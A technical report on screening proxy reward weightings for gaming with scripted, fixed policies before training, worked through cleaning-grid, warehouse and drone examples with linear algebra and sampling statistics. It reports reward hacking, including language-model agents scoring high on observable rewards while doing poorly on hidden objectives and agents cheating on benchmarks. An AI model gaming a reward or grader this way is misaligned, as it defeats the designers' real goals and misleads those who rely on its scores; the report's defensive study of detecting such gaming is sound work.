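# Screening proxy reward functions for gaming with fixed policies before any agent is trained

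## Proxy rewards, gaming and the case for checking before training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and a reward function returns a number, the reward, for that step. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each state. Training adjusts the policy over thousands or millions of steps to increase the expected return. How well the trained agent behaves therefore depends on the reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

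A reward function rarely measures what the designer wants. The true objective may be slow or expensive to measure, so the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward built from quantities that are easier to count. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but can only log clicks and watch-time. Gaming means scoring well on the proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true objective. It is also called reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues think both names are unfair, since the agent has correctly optimised a flawed function. In this report, "gaming" does not imply intent.

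The standard example of proxy gaming is a cleaning robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined one that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so might shut off its camera or cover the mess up. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) simulates such a robot on a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and one disposal bin. The agent can move, vacuum up dirt, or throw a rug over the cell it stands on. The proxy reward at each step is the number of floor cells that a cheap sensor would not read as dirty, while the true objective counts units of dirt dropped in the bin. The agent carries one unit at a time, so it must walk to the bin for every cell it cleans, whereas it can cover a cell on the spot with one action.

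The proxy can give a higher score to an agent that covers dirt without cleaning any of it than to one that delivers all of it to the bin. Suppose each of four dirty cells lies four moves from the bin and two moves from the next dirty cell, the agent starts two moves from the first, and an episode lasts 50 steps. The proxy gives 24 per step when no dirt is visible (the bin does not count), so the maximum is 1,200, and the total drops by one for each step that a dirty cell stays visible. An agent that covers all four cells leaves them visible for 2, 5, 8 and 11 steps and scores 1,174. An agent that delivers the dirt from all four leaves them visible for 2, 12, 22 and 32 steps and scores 1,132.

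Language models can also game a reward without being trained on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models in text versions of older safety gridworlds without telling them the goal. In a tomato-watering task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of what the task's designers wanted.

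### Weighted sums, and where the weights come from

The obvious remedy is to reward only the finished task. For many tasks that fails for a practical reason: an untrained agent almost never finishes by luck, so nearly every episode returns the same zero and training has nothing to work with. Designers add terms for partial progress. Most real tasks also have several sides to begin with. Knox and colleagues list, for driving alone, progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Training needs one number, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

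R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a measured quantity, and the list of w's is the reward weighting. The weights determine how many minutes saved offset one collision, or how much wasted motor effort offsets a centimetre of progress.

Few people have a principled way to set those rates. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published on reinforcement learning for driving how they designed their rewards. The eight groups that described their process had all written a linear reward, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until it drove as they wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares newer systems in which a language model writes the reward as code and revises it based on the trained agent's results. Most of these rewards are also weighted sums, and the later rounds mostly adjust coefficients.

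*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier findings that people struggle to set as few as four reward weights by hand, even in toy problems small enough to write out as a table. A hand-tuned reward may also fail to carry over to other training setups. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth et al. (2023) confirmed in experiments that a designer can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also tune rewards on short training runs, then train the final agent for longer without having checked the reward's effects at that length.

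### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Pan and colleagues sort the errors into three kinds and illustrate each with road traffic.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy includes the same quantities as the true objective but gives them the wrong weights. For example, the true objective might combine commute time with acceleration, because hard acceleration raises emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight would then penalize emissions too little.

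In an *ontological error*, the proxy reward measures a different quantity from the intended one. For example, congestion could be measured by commute time or average speed, which sound interchangeable. In one simulation, where a trained car had to merge onto a highway, larger models learned to stop it on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway kept their speed, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

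*Scope error* means the proxy measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. A city that monitors speed only on its highways can push congestion into side streets.

A search over weights addresses misweighting directly, since somewhere in the space of weightings lies the right one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build one variant of their training method on just this assumption, that the true reward is a linear function of known features. Against the other two errors a search can do much less. In the cleaning grid, where the sensor count is the only term, changing its weight multiplies both agents' scores by the same factor and the rug still wins. The designer has to add a quantity that separates covering from cleaning, such as a count of deliveries, before there is any weight worth searching for. (The boundary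 between the kinds is a little soft. Pan and colleagues file a pandemic-policy proxy that ignores political cost under ontological error, but for a designer who already measures political cost it is a misweighting with the weight at zero.)

It is unclear how much of the trouble in practice comes from weights alone. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of machine-written rewards for a racing game, reports that nearly all of them, even ones that had trained poor drivers, could be re-weighted to correlate almost perfectly with a reward that had trained a good one. Re-weighting and retraining still did not always fix the driving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in post-training (the stage after a model's first, general training), argues that each term in a linear sum adds reward independently, so a model can always collect some reward from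 other terms without answering correctly, and re-tuning the weights only moves the exploit elsewhere. In one failure it describes, the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The argument is probably too strong as a general law, since a large enough weight on a term that really tracks the objective can outweigh the others, but it is a fair warning when the list of quantities contains no such term.

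### The screen in outline

With trial and error, designers discover a bad reward weighting by training an agent on it. With screening, they check for the fault before training, using policies simple enough to write by hand. This method has no settled name or standard algorithm, but it can be outlined briefly.

1. Write a few fixed policies, meaning policies set in advance and never trained on the reward under test. At least one, the intended policy, does the task as the designer wants. The others are exploiting policies, written to collect proxy reward without serving the true objective. Most are short scripts, such as "walk to the nearest dirty cell and cover it".
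2. Run each policy for a number of episodes. Record how much of every rewarded quantity it collects, and how well it does on the true objective where the designer can measure that.
3. Score every policy under every candidate weighting, by multiplying the recorded amounts by the weights and adding up.
4. Flag each weighting that produces a ranking reversal, a case where the proxy reward puts one policy above another and the true objective puts them the other way round. A weighting with no reversal among the fixed policies gets a pass. The designer discards the flagged weightings and spends the training budget on some of those that passed.

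In the cleaning grid, if the designer adds a bonus *b* for every delivery and leaves the sensor's weight at 1, the covering script still collects 1,174 and the delivering script collects 1,132 + 4*b*. These two runs are enough to screen the entire range of bonuses, because the scripts tie at *b* = 10.5 and the screen flags every smaller bonus and passes every larger one.

Knox and colleagues did a minimal version of this comparison on paper. They calculated the returns that published driving rewards would give two imagined drives, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return. Scripts can also reveal such faults in widely used benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two scripts for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated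 tasks for a humanoid robot. One script hops along facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet both earn rewards comparable to those of high-scoring trained policies. However, the researchers turned to scripts only after trained policies had scored well with movements that human raters judged unnatural.

### What training each candidate would cost

The same study gives a realistic training budget. Each full search in its main comparison runs five rounds of eight candidate rewards and trains one policy per candidate, or 40 in all. On most benchmarks, each policy trains for a million steps. On Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, an episode lasts 500 steps, so training one policy takes 2,000 episodes and a full search takes 80,000. A screen with five scripts and 20 episodes per script would take 100 episodes, or 50,000 steps, which is a twentieth of the steps needed to train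 one policy.

The gap widens with the number of weightings, because training has to start again for each one, while the amounts recorded from the scripts can be reused for all of them. A thousand weightings would take a billion steps of training, compared with the same 50,000 steps of running the scripts plus some multiplication.

The difference is less dramatic in machine time, at least for small simulators. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports about 2,200 hours on Nvidia H200 processors for 93 searches on HumanoidBench, or roughly 35 minutes per trained policy. At that rate, training one policy for each of a thousand weightings would take nearly 600 processor-hours, and more if the designer repeats runs to average out luck. A well-funded laboratory could afford that. In some environments, however, training even one policy is too expensive. *Specifying Reward Functions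 for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) works in such environments, so it judges its rewards by how they rank recorded behaviour. These figures exclude the time a person spends writing the scripts, and for a walking robot, a competent intended policy may take longer to write than the reward.

### What a cheap verdict is worth

The saving from screening matters only if the verdicts help predict how agents trained on the proxy reward will behave, and they may be wrong in either direction. Several of the driving rewards score a crash higher than staying parked, even though the groups that designed them had tuned them until the trained agent drove to their satisfaction. So a reward that ranks two behaviours in the wrong order does not necessarily produce an agent that settles on the worse one.

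A pass can mislead as well. Set the delivery bonus in the cleaning grid to 12. The delivering script collects 1,180, the covering script 1,174, and the weighting passes. Now consider an agent that covers two cells and delivers the other two. It collects 1,167 from the sensor and 24 in bonuses, 1,191 in total, more than either script, and it leaves half the dirt under rugs. Nobody wrote that policy down, and training might well find it. (Among mixtures of this sort, full delivery comes out on top only once the bonus exceeds 21.)

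It is unclear how far the behaviour of a few scripts can predict what a learned agent will do. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure, which involves searching a large space of weightings with fixed policies and then training agents on a sample of those weightings. The evidence comes from separate work on the arithmetic of linear rewards, on the theory of when two rewards can rank policies differently, and on agents trained after a partial check.

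## How one set of runs scores many reward weightings

The recorded runs can be used to score every reward weighting because a weighted sum separates what a policy does from how much each behavior counts toward the reward.

Write the reward at one time step as w·φ(s, a). Here φ(s, a) is the list of measured quantities when the agent takes action a in state s, w is the reward weighting, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Many training methods also discount later rewards: they multiply a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. (Without discounting, γ is 1.) The expected return of a policy π is then

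E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the expectation E averages over everything random in it. The weights are the same at every step and in every episode, so they can move outside the sum and the expectation. This leaves μ(π), the vector of the policy's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng derived the return in this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) and called μ the policy's "feature expectations". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the same derivation for episodes with a last step, which is the usual case in a screen.

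Once the designer has estimated μ by averaging over some episodes, scoring each policy under another weighting takes one dot product. This works only because the policies are fixed. A script follows the same route whether a delivery is worth 1 or 100.

The reward totals have to use the same discount factor as training. With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start, so discounting can reverse a ranking when the reward from an exploit comes early and the real task finishes late.

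Abbeel and Ng also show that if an agent flips a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, its totals are the average of theirs. Its return lies between their returns under every weighting, so adding such a mixture to a screen can't reveal anything new. The cleaning-grid agent that covers two cells and delivers the other two mixes the behaviours within one episode, so its totals need not be the average of the scripts' totals. Its two deliveries are exactly halfway between the scripts' zero and four, but its sensor total of 1,167 is above the halfway point of 1,153. The designer could learn that total only by running the agent or working through its steps.

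### A warehouse robot, worked through

Suppose a warehouse robot has to scan incoming items and put them on shelves. The designer plans to train it on the proxy reward

a × scans + shelving events − b × breakages

in which a shelving event is worth 1 and the designer still has to choose a and b. The true objective is the number of items in place at the end of the episode, minus 5 for each breakage.

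The designer writes four scripts. The careful script is the intended policy, and it scans each item once and places it slowly. The rescanner scans a single item over and over. The rusher handles more items but drops some. The idle script does nothing. Their average totals per episode are as follows.

| Script | Scans | Shelving events | Breakages | True objective | Proxy at a = 0.1, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
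| Careful | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Rescanner | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rusher | 16 | 12 | 3 | −3 | 9.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(None of these scripts takes an item down and shelves it again, so shelving events and items in place happen to agree. A trained robot might behave differently.)

The careful script collects 10a + 9 and the rescanner 40a, so the careful script beats the rescanner only if a is below 0.3. The rusher collects 16a + 12 − 3b, so the careful script beats it only if b exceeds 1 + 2a. The idle script collects nothing, so it stays behind the careful script as long as a is not negative. The weighting in the last column meets both conditions, though the rusher's total is close to the careful script's.

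Now let a range from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 3, a rectangle with an area of 3. The careful script wins where a is below 0.3 and b lies between 1 + 2a and 3. That region has an area of

∫ (3 − 1 − 2a) da, from a = 0 to 0.3, = 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51

or 17% of the rectangle. The screen flags the other 83%. The rescanner alone would rule out 70% and the rusher alone 67%, with a large overlap.

This count includes only reversals that involve the intended policy. If it included every pair of policies, no weighting in the rectangle would pass. The true objective scores the idle robot at 0 and the rusher at −3, but the proxy ranks them in that order only when b exceeds 4 + 16a/3, which never happens in the rectangle.

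### Each comparison removes a half-space

In general, a weighting w gives a bad policy B a higher score than a good policy G when w·(μ_B − μ_G) is positive. These weightings form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. For the rescanner and the careful script, the difference in totals is (30, −9, 0). Its dot product with the weighting (a, 1, −b) is 30a − 9, which is positive when a is above 0.3, as before.

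A weighting passes if it lies on the good side of every plane. The passing region is therefore convex, meaning that any blend of two passing weightings also passes. A blend of two failing weightings may also pass. For example, the rusher wins at a = 0, b = 0.9 and the rescanner wins at a = 0.4, b = 3, but the careful script wins halfway between them, at a = 0.2, b = 1.95. So a designer who tries two weightings and finds that both fail can't rule out the ones between them.

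Researchers who infer rewards from preferences use the same geometry. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) treats each ranked pair of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) as a half-space that rules out some weightings, and proves that random half-spaces shrink the remaining set exponentially. But scripts are not random, and two that exploit a reward in the same way produce almost the same plane. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) checked a dense grid of weightings to measure the share that satisfied all such constraints. The remaining region was a thin wedge in some layouts of its test environment and much larger in others, which the paper attributes to the directions of the differences in totals, not the amount of feedback. In the warehouse, the idle script rules out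 no weightings, so adding ten more like it would not help.

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) uses many more constraints. It keeps only weightings under which an expert's return is at most a small margin below that of any possible policy. Because there are infinitely many of these constraints, it uses a separation oracle, a routine that takes a proposed weighting and either accepts it or returns a constraint that the weighting violates. A screen uses only the few constraints its scripts supply, so it takes less computation and rejects fewer weightings.

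### Weightings that differ only in scale

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number without changing the ranking. The weightings (0.1, 1, −1.5) and (1, 10, −15) are therefore equivalent for screening, and a search over all three weights would spend most of its time on duplicates. The warehouse example avoids this by fixing the weight on shelving at 1, which is convenient but assumes the designer already knows that shelving should have a positive weight. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) instead requires the weighting to have length 1 as a vector, which leaves n − 1 free numbers for n weights. Another common choice is to make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

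The choice affects a screen's percentages. Suppose the designer keeps the signs of the warehouse weights, makes their sizes add up to 1, and spreads the candidates evenly over all such weightings. With the same four scripts, 5% of the candidates pass instead of 17%. If the designer keeps the rectangle and extends b to 10, 26% pass. A figure such as "83% flagged" therefore depends at least as much on the range of weightings as on the scripts, so comparing it across studies would probably be a mistake.

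If weights are drawn from the same range for a quantity whose units put it in the thousands and one that never exceeds ten, the larger quantity will determine almost every comparison. Dividing each quantity by a typical value before drawing the weights avoids this. A constant reward per step doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length, but if episodes can end early, it acts as an extra feature, the number of steps, and favours policies that prolong episodes.

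### Searching the weightings

With the totals in a table, the basic search is short.

```
M    = table of feature totals, one row per script
good = the intended script

for each weighting w in the list of candidates:
    scores = M · w
    if any other script scores more than good:
        flag w and record which script won
    else:
        pass w and record good's lead over the runner-up
```

The candidate weightings can come from a grid. With steps of 0.01, a grid over the warehouse rectangle contains 30,401 weightings, of which 5,130 (16.9%) pass. Grids become impractical as the number of weights grows. Ten values for each of nine free weights make a billion combinations.

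Random sampling works better. With 10,000 random draws, the standard error on a pass rate of 17% is about 0.4 percentage points, however many weights there are. To cover all directions evenly, the designer can draw each weight from a normal distribution and divide by the length of the resulting vector. Sampling can still miss small regions. If one weighting in 100,000 passes, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 draws will include no passing weighting.

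Linear programming can prove that a whole range of weightings is free of reversals, which neither of the other approaches can do. This works because one script's lead over another is linear in the weights, and a linear program finds the exact maximum of a linear expression under linear constraints.

```
for each other script B:
    maximise    w · (μ_B − μ_good)
    subject to  the limits on w

    if the maximum is above 0:
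        w is the weighting that favours B the most
    else:
        no weighting within the limits favours B
```

In the warehouse rectangle, the weighting that most favors the rescanner has a = 1 and puts it 21 points ahead of the careful script. The weighting that most favors the rusher has a = 1 and b = 0 and puts it 9 points ahead. If the designer narrows the range to a between 0 and 0.25 and b between 1.6 and 3, the rescanner's best result is 1.5 points behind the careful script and the rusher's is 0.3 behind. Every weighting in the smaller rectangle therefore passes, including those that no grid would have listed. With a plain rectangle, the designer can find the maximum by hand by setting each weight to one of its limits. The program becomes useful when the limit on one weight depends on others, for example when no single penalty may exceed the sum of the bonuses.

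The same method can find the weighting with the most room for error by maximising a margin t, where the intended script must beat every other script by at least t. Abbeel and Ng use this step in their algorithm. They limit the length of the weight vector w, which turns the linear program into a quadratic one, equivalent to training a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two groups of points). A screen with scripts would stop there, but their algorithm then trains an agent on that weighting, adds the agent's totals to the list of policies to beat, and repeats until no weighting gives the expert a lead larger than a small tolerance.

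In the warehouse, the largest margin is 6, at a = 0 and b = 3, which gives no reward for scanning. That makes sense given these totals, since the two exploiting scripts scan more than the careful one. But the designer may have included scans to reward partial progress. The margin between scripts doesn't measure whether an agent can learn from the reward, so maximising it can remove the terms that make learning possible.

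Shi and Knox's method repeatedly picks a pair of outcomes whose plane cuts the remaining region of weights roughly in half, asks a person which outcome is better, and discards the half that conflicts with the answer. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the error the designer will tolerate. The search needs no runs because the outcomes are invented lists of totals, but these totals may not be achievable by any policy. Shi and Knox also train no agents on the weights they obtain, whereas in *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) every candidate reward requires a training run.

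### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum of features can still be non-linear in the state because, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, the features themselves can be non-linear functions of the state. Squared speed, for example, can be computed at each step and totalled like any other feature. Feature totals are not enough when the search changes how a feature is computed, or when the reward depends on an episode as a whole.

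For example, the warehouse designer might decide to reward only one scan per item. The rescanner's total of 40 scans doesn't show whether it scanned 40 items or one item 40 times. With stored trajectories, the designer can recount the scans, and the rescanner now gets credit for one, while the careful script still gets 10 and the rusher 16. The careful script then beats the rescanner at every a, so only the rusher still rules out any weightings, and the share of the rectangle that passes rises from 17% to 33%. Totals are also not enough to calculate a bonus for episodes without breakages. An average of three breakages could mean three in every episode or 30 in one episode out of ten, and the two policies would earn very different bonuses.

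So for non-linear rewards, the designer stores the trajectories, or at least every quantity a candidate reward might use, and recomputes the reward step by step. For the five scripts and 50,000 steps in the earlier estimate, each candidate requires 50,000 reward calculations instead of five dot products. The simulator needs to run again only if a candidate uses a quantity the designer didn't record.

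*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses stored trajectories to check rewards that a language model has written as code. It calls a reward order-preserving if successful trajectories earn higher returns than failed ones, and it tells the model how often this holds. The check requires no retraining, and the only information it needs about the true objective is whether each trajectory succeeded. Successful trajectories tend to be shorter, so a reward that gives a small positive amount at every step can fail the check just because failed trajectories last longer. Such a reward would often deserve to fail, because an agent might put off success to keep collecting it.

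*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* argues that checking stored trajectories can have an advantage over training, because the check compares how two rewards rank every trajectory, while a trained policy's performance reflects only the behaviour that training selected. The argument assumes a large and diverse set of trajectories, which a handful of scripts does not provide.

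Linear programming no longer works once the search includes thresholds or exponents. Evolutionary search is one alternative.

```
population = random settings of the reward's parameters

repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    for each setting p in the population:
        recompute every script's average return under p
        lead   = good's return − best return among the others
        spread = highest return − lowest return
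        fitness of p = lead / spread   (lowest possible if spread is 0)
    keep the fittest settings
    refill the population with mixed and slightly altered copies
```

Dividing by the spread stops the search from raising the fitness just by scaling up the whole reward. Searching for low fitness instead finds settings that favour an exploit. Neither search is guaranteed to find the best or worst setting. The search can also overfit to the scripts. With enough parameters, it might place a speed limit just below the rusher's usual speed, and a slightly slower rusher would then collect the full reward. Keeping a few scripts out of the search and testing the winning reward on them would catch some of these cases.

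### A sweep over medical rewards

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) tested many reward weightings on a fixed batch of recorded behaviour. They focused on settings such as hospitals, where nobody can try out a new policy just as an experiment. They asked which rewards a designer could responsibly use from past records alone, and called a weighting admissible if it met two constraints.

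The consistency constraint requires the policy trained on the weighting and the recorded behaviour to have returns within a set factor of each other under that weighting. A policy fails if it appears to do either far worse or far better than the recorded behaviour. The evaluability constraint requires the records to contain enough evidence about the policy, which means that a cautious lower estimate of its return must not fall too far below the main estimate.

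Prasad and colleagues used two standard control problems, Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), and a simulator of HIV treatment. Each had three features and a batch of trajectories from a deliberately imperfect expert, with 1,000 trajectories in each control problem. They swept over weightings whose absolute values add up to 1, trained a policy for each, and kept the admissible weightings, which formed distinct clusters. These typically put positive weight on reaching the goal in the control problems and on the count of white blood cells that target the virus in the HIV simulator, consistent with the rewards used to train the experts.

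Prasad and colleagues also applied the method to records of 6,883 intensive-care admissions, to design a reward for deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. The three features were penalties for long ventilation, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. The admissible weightings clustered where the penalty for abnormal vital signs was large, which favours keeping patients on the ventilator for longer. They note that this cluster may reflect clinicians' existing bias towards caution in taking patients off the ventilator.

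Unlike a screen with scripted policies, the study trains a policy for every weighting, which adds computation. Only the recorded behaviour's totals can be reused across comparisons. The study also has no separate true objective and no policies that exploit the proxy. It judges a weighting by how far the trained policy strays from past practice, so a weighting can pass because its policy reproduces the clinicians' mistakes.

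Estimating the totals was also harder because the researchers could not run the new policies on patients. Instead, they gave more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would also have been likely to make, which can leave very little usable data. For a reward that penalised only long ventilation, the test records gave about as much evidence about the resulting policy as two trajectories would. Moving to a nearby admissible weighting raised that to about 13. A designer with a simulator and a scripted policy can run more episodes.

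### Reweighting 3,360 trajectories

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, reweighted recorded behaviour without training anything. Their test environment gives language models a data-science task, such as predicting which customers will leave a bank, and scores the result on hidden test data. While a model works, the environment also computes a reward with weights of 0.55 for predictive performance, 0.15 for planning and 0.30 for code quality. The full reward also caps the penalties at 60% of the weighted total and adds a minimum reward for progress, so it is not quite a weighted sum.

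The researchers took 3,360 trajectories, 336 for each of ten tasks, and recomputed the reward under 15 sets of weights. They excluded the final submission and the hidden test from the reward, then measured how well it ranked the trajectories within each task by hidden-test quality. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the original weights averaged 0.176. The other sets ranged from 0.050, when only code quality counted, to 0.239, when only performance counted. None of the weightings made the reward a good guide to quality, which suggests that better weights alone would not fix it.

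Another comparison in the study comes closer to screening a reward function. The researchers compared agents instructed to maximise the reward with agents that had the same workflow but no such instructions. With the weights on performance and code quality swapped, the two versions of the reward-maximising agents still earned 0.021 and 0.026 more reward than the ordinary agents, but their hidden-test quality was 0.050 and 0.039 lower. This is a ranking reversal, although the difference in reward is very small.

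The behaviour in GRACE-DS came from eight language models rather than scripts. The models saw rewards computed with the original weights while they worked, so their trajectories may include reactions to one of the weightings under test, which scripted trajectories would not. The researchers tried only 15 weightings, all chosen by hand, so this was a sensitivity check rather than a search.

Agents were rerun separately under each of the 15 sets of weights, with 120 episodes per set. Average hidden-test quality ranged from 0.496 to 0.550, and none of the alternatives differed clearly from the original weights. Since the agents were not trained on these rewards, the result can't show how much the weights would matter in training.

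### Sampling error and false reversals

The totals are averages over a limited number of episodes, so some verdicts will be wrong by chance. For a single weighting, the designer subtracts the bad script's score from the intended script's score in each episode. The mean of these differences is the estimated lead, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of episodes. The designer can also store the covariance matrix Σ of the per-episode differences in totals, which records how much each difference varies and how they vary together. The standard error for any weighting w is then √(w·Σw / n).

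At a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the careful script leads the rusher by only 0.9. Suppose only breakages vary between episodes and they happen independently, so the number per episode has a standard deviation of about √3, or 1.7. Each breakage subtracts 1.5 points, so the lead has a standard deviation of 2.6. With 20 episodes, its standard error is 0.58, and the screen would wrongly flag this weighting about 6% of the time. With 100 episodes, the standard error drops to 0.26, and a wrong flag becomes very unlikely.

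Running every script on the same random seeds often improves the comparison with less compute. A seed fixes the chance events in an episode, such as which items arrive and where they belong, and a hard delivery schedule will lower the scores of both the careful script and the rusher. Suppose each script's score has a standard deviation of 3 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.2 with separate seeds and 1.9 with shared seeds. Getting the same reduction with separate seeds would take five times as many episodes. The simulator should generate the layout and arrivals separately from any randomness in the robot's movements. Otherwise, the scripts' different actions will soon put them in different conditions despite the shared seed.

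Tsymbalov and colleagues pair their comparisons in this way, matching the data split, repeat, model, task and randomness setting. Without matching, large differences between tasks can reverse a correlation. In their results, the correlation between final reward and hidden-test quality was positive within nine of the ten tasks but slightly negative when they pooled all the episodes.

Testing thousands of weightings also produces false alarms. If the tests were independent, the designer could expect a fixed share of them to be false alarms. The GRACE-DS rerun compares 14 alternative weightings with the original in each of three groupings. Of these 42 comparisons, two have 95% confidence intervals that narrowly exclude zero, which is about the number that independent tests would produce by chance.

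A screen's tests are far from independent because every weighting uses the same estimated totals, so one bad estimate moves a whole plane. Suppose the rusher averages 2.5 breakages in the sample instead of 3. The careful script then appears to need b above 1.2 + 2.4a, and the share of the rectangle that passes falls from 17% to 14.4%. Out of 10,000 random weightings, about 260 would be falsely flagged because of this one error. Correcting it requires more episodes, since any additional weightings would use the same estimates.

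The shared totals also have an advantage: if they are accurate, every verdict is accurate at once. Abbeel and Ng prove a result of this kind for their algorithm. With k features between 0 and 1, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

episodes of the expert for the final policy to come within ε of the expert's return, with probability at least 1 − δ, under any true weighting whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The number of weightings doesn't appear in the formula. For three features, a discount of 0.99, an error of 5% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it gives about 11,500 episodes. That is far more than most screens would need, since the formula has to cover the worst case.

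A more practical approach is to put a confidence interval around each difference in totals and assume the least favourable value in every interval. Prasad and colleagues calculate their lower estimates in a similar way, taking the low end of a feature's total if its weight is positive and the high end if it is negative. The warehouse has three features and three comparisons with the careful script, so there are nine intervals. Extending each about 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate keeps the chance that any of the nine misses the true difference to roughly 5%. The chance of a wrong verdict stays within that limit however many weightings the designer tries. If only the breakages vary, 20 episodes leave the weighting a = 0.1, b = 1.5 undecided, because the uncertainty of 1.6 points is larger than the lead of 0.9. With 100 episodes the uncertainty falls to 0.7, and the weighting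 passes.

Intervals for the totals also protect against bias when the designer picks the weighting with the largest lead. That weighting tends to be one where sampling errors happened to increase the intended script's lead, so its lead is usually an overestimate. The simplest check is to rerun the scripts on new seeds and score only the chosen weightings.

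## Choosing the fixed policies and the rule for flagging a proxy

Running more episodes makes the totals more accurate, but it can't reveal an exploit that no script attempts. The verdicts also depend on how far ahead an exploiting policy must score before the designer rejects the weighting.

In an invented example, a drone inspects a bridge with 12 cracks and has to fly close to the surface to find them. The proxy reward is 5 points for each new crack it photographs and 50 for filing a report at the end. The true objective is the number of cracks in the filed report, or zero if the drone files no report. The intended script finds 10 cracks, files its report and earns 100 points.

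### What each kind of policy can reveal

An idle policy does nothing until the episode ends, and any policy the designer wants should score higher. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests for language models. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks ask for a change that the airline's rules forbid, and on these the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

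A random policy picks each available action with equal probability. It behaves much like an agent at the start of training, so its totals show which rewards such an agent will find by chance. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* reports that random actions in the cleaning grid easily cover dirt but rarely deliver it. The random policy's score is also a baseline for judging the other scores.

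The intended policy sets the score to beat, and it can also expose faults. If it scores badly, either the reward or the script is broken. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks that no AI agent had passed without cheating in Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of work done at a computer terminal. In 14 of them, the task author's own reference solution failed. They also warn that a reference solution that passes shows only that the grader accepts one good route. Designers with the resources should probably write two intended scripts in different styles, in case the reward penalises one of them.

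A careless but productive policy, like the rusher in the warehouse, does real work quickly but causes damage. It tests whether the penalties are large enough. It can be hard to rank. For example, a drone that misses four cracks per bridge but inspects twice as many bridges might be worth having, and the designer has to decide whether it is before the screen can use that policy.

Scripted exploiters are the most direct test, though they only find faults that the designer already suspects. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues against relying on observations of current agents instead, though that would be easier. It found 24 tasks with open shortcuts in AutoLab, an agent benchmark, yet several agents completed such tasks honestly. The shortcuts remain open after an honest run, so a later agent may take them.

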